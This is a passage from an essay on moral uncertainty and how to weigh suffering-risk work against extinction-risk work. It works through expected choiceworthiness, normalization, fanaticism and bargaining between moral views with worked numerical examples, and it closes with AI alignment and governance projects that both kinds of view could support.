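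His illustrative calculation doesn't test those judgements, because its scale starts at zero and leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* calls a similar feature of a later essay in the series a major mistake. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse, who co-wrote two of the essays with MacAskill, replies that they left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, and that they don't think such futures are very unlikely or worth ignoring. That is a reasonable limit for an essay, but it means the 36-to-1 figure can't be used to rank s-risk work.

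### Leaving the decision to wiser descendants

MacAskill's argument from option value also starts from moral uncertainty, but it favours ensuring that humanity survives. Wiser descendants could spread through space if that turned out to be good and stay on Earth if it didn't, whereas extinction is irreversible. MacAskill has suggested that they could also choose to let humanity die out. Some people think this option value is so great that a credence of between 1 and 20 percent in upside-focused views would make preventing extinction a top priority.

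Gloor replies that people careful and compassionate enough to give up space colonisation for moral reasons would probably avoid most of the suffering anyway. S-risks mainly arise in futures where such people are not in charge, and the argument is weaker there. Rozendal (2019), in *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, separates two conditions that the argument depends on: our descendants must be able to change course, and they must want to. A dictator might be able to change course but not want to. A divided civilisation might have many well-meaning members but be unable to coordinate them.

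Suppose, again with invented numbers, that wise descendants control 60 of 100 possible futures and careless or cruel ones control the other 40. Each future controlled by wise descendants contains 1 unit of suffering, and each of the others contains 100. Wise descendants could then prevent at most 60 of the 4,060 units, or about 1.5 percent, even though they control most of the futures.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept this reasoning, though they favour reducing extinction risk. In their model, the value of the future lay between −0.9 and 0.9 with 90 percent probability, and the option of not colonising space added only 0.07. The guide adds that if people begin to settle space before they have reflected properly, the distances between settlements could make it very hard to coordinate a change of course later.

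Gloor gives option value some weight. Some suffering might remain even in a future run by thoughtful people, and they could reduce it. They may also discover something that changes our view of the problem, such as a great deal of existing suffering that only a surviving civilisation could relieve. And if people come to hold upside-focused views after long reflection, they would be shaping the future, so it may turn out better by the standards of those views than it looks now. Gloor concludes that these considerations make option value highly relevant only for someone with a reasonably large credence in upside-focused views.

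An exchange on LessWrong shows how much the argument depends on a person's initial moral view. One participant claimed that almost all s-risks arise because some civilisations hate suffering, presumably since this gives others a reason to threaten them with it. The other found it equally plausible that such civilisations reduce suffering overall, and said he would wait until this became clearer, even if he cared only about suffering. The first answered that modest moral uncertainty could easily justify a "wait and see" approach, but that this approach would not work for someone committed to a suffering-focused view. The second replied that he had been speaking from his own moral uncertainty.

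Waiting makes sense for someone who is morally uncertain only if the important options will still be there later. Extinction would remove them, but so would a permanent dictatorship or an AI system that nobody could correct, and either of these last two could also cause s-risks. A person who wants to leave the decision to wiser descendants therefore has to care about who will be in control, as well as whether anyone survives.

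## How different ways of weighing moral views change the answer

People who agree about the facts and have the same credences can still disagree about s-risks if they combine moral views differently. One rule, premise (3) of the objection, is that a cause's priority should be proportional to one's credence in the views that favour it. Expected choiceworthiness, the most popular rule among philosophers who study moral uncertainty, works differently.

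An option's choiceworthiness on a moral view is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that view is true. To find the expected choiceworthiness of an option *o*, multiply its choiceworthiness on each view by your credence in that view, then add up the results:

EC(*o*) = *c*₁ × CW₁(*o*) + *c*₂ × CW₂(*o*) + …

Here *c*₁ is your credence in the first view, and CW₁(*o*) is how choiceworthy option *o* is on that view. Under this rule, you choose the option with the highest total.

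Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, describes someone who could tell a lie to avoid a trivial social awkwardness. She has credence 1/3 in Kantian ethics, on which lying is a serious wrong, and 2/3 in classical utilitarianism, on which this lie does a little good. Telling the truth scores 10 on the Kantian view and 1 on the utilitarian one, while lying scores −100 and 2. Telling the truth has an expected choiceworthiness of 4 and lying −32, so she should tell the truth even though she thinks lying is probably right. In the same way, someone with little credence in suffering-focused ethics might have to put s-risks first if enough is at stake on that view, so premise (3) is false under this rule.

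MacAskill and colleagues defend the rule by comparing moral uncertainty with uncertainty about facts. Someone who is unsure whether chickens are persons may not know whether she lacks facts about their experiences or an understanding of what makes something a person. It would be strange if she had to find out which of these she lacks before deciding whether to eat chicken. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant 2025) points out that the comparison is imperfect, because two moral views may have no common unit, whereas a gambler can measure every outcome in dollars.

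### Choosing a common unit

On his website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik shows that the result of averaging moral views can depend on the unit used to compare them. Jim has a fairly painless life until he develops cancer at 23 and suffers for several months before dying. A traditional utilitarian thinks his life contained ten times as much happiness as suffering, and scores it +10 and −1. A weak negative utilitarian thinks it contained ten times as much suffering as happiness. If both views give the happiness the same score, the negative utilitarian's scores are +10 and −100, and someone with credence 0.5 in each view gets an average of −40.5. If they give the suffering the same score, the negative utilitarian's scores are +0.1 and −1, and the average is +4.05. Jim's life is bad in expectation on the first calculation and good on the second, even though each view's ratio of happiness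 to suffering is the same in both.

The same thing can happen when you choose between preventing extinction and preventing s-risks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that you have credence 0.8 in view A, which has an exchange rate of 1, and 0.2 in view B, which has an exchange rate of 100. You could spend your budget on survival work (E), which yields 1 unit of happiness in expectation, or on s-risk work (S), which averts 0.1 units of suffering.

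| Common unit | Option | Score on view A | Score on view B | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | E | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Happiness | S | 0.1 | 10 | 2.08 |
| Suffering | E | 1 | 0.01 | 0.802 |
| Suffering | S | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

On view B, s-risk work is ten times as good as survival work whichever unit you choose. But changing the unit from happiness to suffering divides all of view B's scores by 100, so the view has far less influence on the average. S-risk work has the higher average only if a unit of suffering counts more than 40 times as much on view B as on view A.

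You might be able to choose the unit by asking why view B has such a high exchange rate. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, discusses someone who is unsure whether badly off people's interests count twice as much as other people's. If the reason is that deprivation is an additional evil, the badly off matter more than a classical utilitarian thinks. If the reason is that well-off people can't reasonably demand equal concern from others, the well off matter less. If there is no further reason, we can only say that the interests of the badly off count between one and two times as much as they do for a classical utilitarian.

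Similarly, someone might accept view B because they think agony is much worse than classical utilitarians realise. They should then treat happiness as the common unit, which favours s-risk work. Someone who accepts view B because they see little reason to create happiness should instead treat suffering as the common unit. If view B's exchange rate has no further explanation, its weight on suffering could be anywhere from 1 to 100 times view A's. That range includes the threshold of 40, so it doesn't settle the matter.

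The Asymmetry about creating lives is usually grouped with the views that discount happiness. If you replace view B with a version of the Asymmetry that agrees with view A about suffering, survival work scores 0.8 and s-risk work scores 0.1. S-risk work would score higher only if your credence in view A were below 0.1. So under expected choiceworthiness, a modest credence in the Asymmetry supports s-risk work less than the same credence in a view on which suffering is exceptionally bad.

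MacAskill and colleagues think that moral views can share a universal scale even if they have little else in common. In their view, an option has a certain amount of choiceworthiness, just as an object has a certain mass and not merely more or less mass than other objects. Two views could then rank every option the same way but differ in how much is at stake. For example, a woman who has always put her family first might come to believe that everyone counts equally. She could conclude that her family matters less than she thought, or that strangers matter as much as she thought her family did. She would make the same choices either way, but more would be at stake on the second conclusion.

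This explains how a comparison could be true, but not how to find out which one is. MacAskill and colleagues recommend using intuition and argument, as elsewhere in ethics, and suggest dividing credence among versions of a view with different stakes. In the example, you could divide your credence in view B equally between the version that matches view A on happiness and the version that matches it on suffering. S-risk work then scores 1.09 and survival work 0.90. But you could instead keep view B fixed and divide your credence in view A equally between the original version and one on which everything matters 100 times as much. Survival work then scores 40.6 and s-risk work 6.04, even though you are unsure about the same ratio between the two views' stakes. The average gives more weight to whichever view might have the larger stakes, so you also need to judge which view's stakes are in doubt.

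For views that can't be compared on any scale, MacAskill and colleagues propose variance normalization, which rescales each view's scores so that they have the same variance, or spread. If the options are survival work, s-risk work and doing nothing, survival work scores 1.82 and s-risk work 0.62. On each view, the better kind of work is ten times as good as the other, so once the stakes are equal, the view with more credence determines which scores higher.

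The result can depend on how you count the options, a problem that MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge. With credence 0.53 in view B and 0.47 in view A, s-risk work wins. But if you list s-risk work as two equally good projects, survival work wins instead.

Baker's more basic objection is that normalization ignores how much is at stake. He imagines someone who has equal credence in Peter Singer's demanding view about helping people in poverty and in Dudeism, a religion based on a film character, which tells people to take it easy. After normalization, this person has as much reason to bowl and drink cocktails as to save lives. Normalization would likewise prevent a minority view about s-risks from prevailing by having much higher stakes.

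### When one view swamps the rest

Without normalization, a view with very low credence can determine which option is chosen. In another of Baker's examples, a person has credence 0.99999 in a moderate view and 0.00001 in a fanatical one. One option scores 10 on the moderate view and 5 on the fanatical view, while the other scores 5 and 1,000,000. The second option has the higher expected score, about 15 compared with 10, although the person is almost certain that it is the wrong choice.

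If happiness is the common unit, preventing severe suffering has infinite value on a lexical view. Any credence above zero in that view, even one in a billion, is then enough to favor s-risk work over survival work, provided s-risk work does more to prevent such suffering. But this is a poor argument for s-risk work, because the same person may also have a tiny credence in a view on which human survival has infinite value. They may even have some credence in views on which s-risk work is infinitely wrong. The expected choiceworthiness of s-risk work would then be infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

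MacAskill and colleagues reply that uncertainty about facts creates the same difficulty, since going to church might lead to an infinitely good heaven. They argue that the best solution for factual uncertainty will probably work for moral uncertainty too. Baker tests several solutions, including a ceiling on how much any option can count. With a ceiling of 100, the moderate view prevails in his example. But if one view has credence 0.49 and 100,000 points at stake, and another has credence 0.51 and 10,000 points, the ceiling makes both stakes count as about 100, so the second view wins. Arguments about s-risks involve enormous stakes, so a low ceiling could make the priority of s-risks depend almost entirely on credence again.

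Another response is to question whether lexical views have infinite stakes. A lexical view could agree with classical utilitarianism about how bad torture is, and treat happiness as infinitely less important. MacAskill and colleagues make a similar point about an absolute ban on lying. They find it more natural to read the stakes as infinite, but suggest giving some credence to both readings.

Suppose you have credence 0.01 in a lexical view and 0.99 in classical utilitarianism. The 0.99 includes 0.1 in a version that agrees with the lexical view about torture but also places happiness in the higher tier of value, which takes precedence over everything else. If all the suffering at stake is as bad as torture, survival work scores 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 in the higher tier, and s-risk work scores 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.011. Survival work scores higher, so a small credence in a lexical view need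 not determine which work to prioritize.

One view can also swamp others when the population is large. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, compare the Total View, on which a world's value is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, with rivals such as the Average View, on which it is the average. Suppose a world's people have an average wellbeing of 10, and we add one person with a wellbeing of 5. The total rises by 5 whatever the size of the population. The average falls by 0.5 if there were nine people before, but by only about 0.000005 if there were a million. If a unit of total wellbeing on the first view counts the same as a unit of average wellbeing on the second, someone with credence 0.01 in the Total View and 0.99 in the Average View should favour adding the person if the world already has at least 99 people.

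Greaves and Ord reach similar conclusions about extinction and space settlement. As populations grow, the Total View eventually outweighs the other views given any credence above zero, as long as the common unit doesn't change with population size. They think it at least very plausible that real populations are large enough for this to happen. Tarsney and Thomas argue that appeals to the scale of future populations may succeed in practice even for people who reject views that simply add up value.

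Greaves and Ord's results don't necessarily count against s-risk work, even though the Total View makes a large, happy future so important, because they also hold for versions of that view that give extra weight to the worse off. The stakes on a suffering-weighted total view grow with population just as fast as they do on the ordinary one. If a future a million times larger multiplied every score in the earlier table by a million, the order of the options would stay the same. A large population can therefore leave the Average View with almost no influence on the answer without settling the choice between view A and view B.

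On critical-level views, adding a person makes the world better only if their wellbeing exceeds some positive threshold. Greaves and Ord find that one of these views, rather than the Total View, may prevail in large populations. With credence 0.8 in the Total View, which has a threshold of 0, and 0.2 in a view with a threshold of 10, the average threshold is 2. A future with a vast number of people at a wellbeing of 1 would then be extremely bad, even if nobody in it suffered very much.

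### Bargaining between views

Many morally uncertain donors divide their money. Kaczmarek and colleagues defend a qualified version of this practice. They imagine a representative for each moral view, who receives a share of the resources equal to the donor's credence in that view. The representatives can spend their shares as they like, and they can also make deals with each other.

In the main example, Jane is equally divided between total utilitarianism, on which creating happy people is good, and anti-natalism, on which creating people is wrong. She can fund a fertility charity, a contraception charity or malaria nets. The fertility charity scores 10 on the first view and −10 on the second, the contraception charity scores −10 and 10, and the nets score 3 on both. If she splits her money evenly between the fertility and contraception charities, the effects cancel out on both views. Representatives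 of both views would prefer the nets to this split.

Kaczmarek and colleagues use the Nash bargaining solution to choose among possible deals. It multiplies the representatives' gains over what happens if they fail to agree, and selects the deal with the highest product. In Jane's case, failing to agree scores 0 on both views, so spending everything on nets gives 3 × 3 = 9, the highest product available. Multiplying all the scores on one view by ten would make every product ten times as large, so the nets would still win. The representatives therefore don't need a common unit, and a view doesn't gain extra influence because its stakes are astronomical. Tomasik also prefers this kind of bargaining to an average.

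If survival work and s-risk work are the only options, the representatives of view A and view B have nothing to trade. Survival work gets 80 percent of the budget and s-risk work gets 20 percent, as premise (3) implies. This split scores 0.82 on view A and 2.8 on view B, in view B's happiness units.

Adding a shared project (C) changes the result. With the whole budget, C would score 0.9 on view A and 8 on view B. It is not the top option on either view, but it beats the 80/20 division on both. The gains over that division are 0.08 and 5.2, and their product is 0.416. Moving a tenth of the budget to survival work would reduce the product to 0.405, and moving a tenth to s-risk work would reduce it to zero by eliminating view A's gain. The shared project therefore gets the whole budget. S-risks now receive far more help than premise (3) would suggest, although view B still has a credence of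 only 0.2.

This result partly depends on the formula. Kaczmarek and colleagues use credence to divide the resources but give each representative's gain equal weight in the product. In earlier work on bargaining, Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt also weight the gains by credence. If we did that here and kept the 80/20 fallback, about 57 percent of the budget would go to the shared project and 43 percent to survival work.

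Bargaining is also harder to apply when someone can't divide a choice. A person who must choose one career could hold a lottery with an 80 percent chance of survival work. But under the same procedure, someone with credence 0.1 in a view that requires killing an innocent man could have a 10 percent chance of killing him. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether that is acceptable. They also consider choosing the option the lottery would be most likely to select. In the career case this is survival work, and the minority view has no influence unless the representatives can make a deal.

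Another difficulty is deciding which choices to bundle together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a woman who must decide whether to kill one person to save two, and whether to fund work on homelessness or extinction risk. If a different decision matters most on each of her two moral views, the views' representatives can trade, but only if she considers the decisions together. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest bundling whatever plans a person can decide on now. This seems reasonable, though it makes the answer depend partly on how far ahead someone can plan.

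Under My Favourite Theory, a simpler rule, people act on the view in which they have the most credence. Survival work would then get the whole budget, and s-risk work would get nothing even if view B had a credence of 0.49. The result also depends on how finely we divide moral views. Someone with credence 0.3 in classical utilitarianism and 0.1 in each of seven suffering-focused views would have to follow classical utilitarianism, despite being 70 percent confident in suffering-focused ethics. This kind of problem, which Greaves and Ord raise, seems a good reason to reject the rule.

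| Method | E and S available | E, S and C available |
|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness, happiness as unit | S | C |
| Expected choiceworthiness, suffering as unit | E | E |
| Variance normalization | E | C |
| Bargaining with equally weighted gains | 80 percent E, 20 percent S | C |
| My Favourite Theory | E | E |

### AI projects that both kinds of view could support

A real project could serve as C only if it did enough good on both views. In the example, it must score more than 0.82 on view A (82 percent of the score for survival work) but needs only 2.8 on view B (28 percent of the score for s-risk work). A compromise therefore has to be very good on the majority view but only moderately good on the minority view. Nobody has measured AI projects this way, so deciding which ones might qualify is a matter of judgement.

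One is research on cooperation between AI systems, such as the work on safer bargaining in the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 update. A war between powerful AI systems could cause enormous suffering and also destroy a flourishing civilisation, so people with upside-focused views have reason to support this research. But if they think misaligned AI is a much greater threat to survival than conflict, they may consider the research less than 82 percent as good as their first choice.

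Some alignment research looks more promising, such as the center's research on malevolent traits in language models, since such traits would be dangerous on almost any view. Developers could also try to keep an AI system's goals far from any goal that would be worse than extinction, so that a single error, such as a reversed sign, couldn't turn the intended goal into the worse one. If safeguards like this take few resources and don't make alignment less likely to succeed, someone with view A gives up almost nothing by supporting them. Alignment researchers are probably best placed to develop them, since the work requires a detailed understanding of how advanced systems are built and trained.

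AI governance could also serve both views if it stopped a dictator or small group from using AI to take permanent control. This would reduce the risk of large-scale cruelty and leave more people able to shape a good future. If MacAskill's 2025 essay is right that improving the futures in which humanity survives matters more than making survival more likely, this kind of governance might even be better on view A than survival work.

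Alignment work in general is a more doubtful candidate from a suffering-focused standpoint, because it is hard to tell whether more of it increases or reduces s-risks overall. It makes complete success more likely, but it could also lead to more near misses, help humanity spread suffering through space, or give a cruel person an obedient system. But AI companies will try to align their systems whether or not altruistic researchers help, and a badly aligned system might cause suffering of its own.

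People with different moral views could still support a package of alignment and s-risk work. Suppose that spending the whole budget on alignment would score 1 on view A but −1 on view B, because it slightly increases s-risks. Spending it all on s-risk work would score 0.1 on view A and 10 on view B. If 80 percent goes to alignment and 20 percent to s-risk work, the package scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82 on view A and 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 on view B. The package is good on both views, even though alignment work alone is bad on view B.
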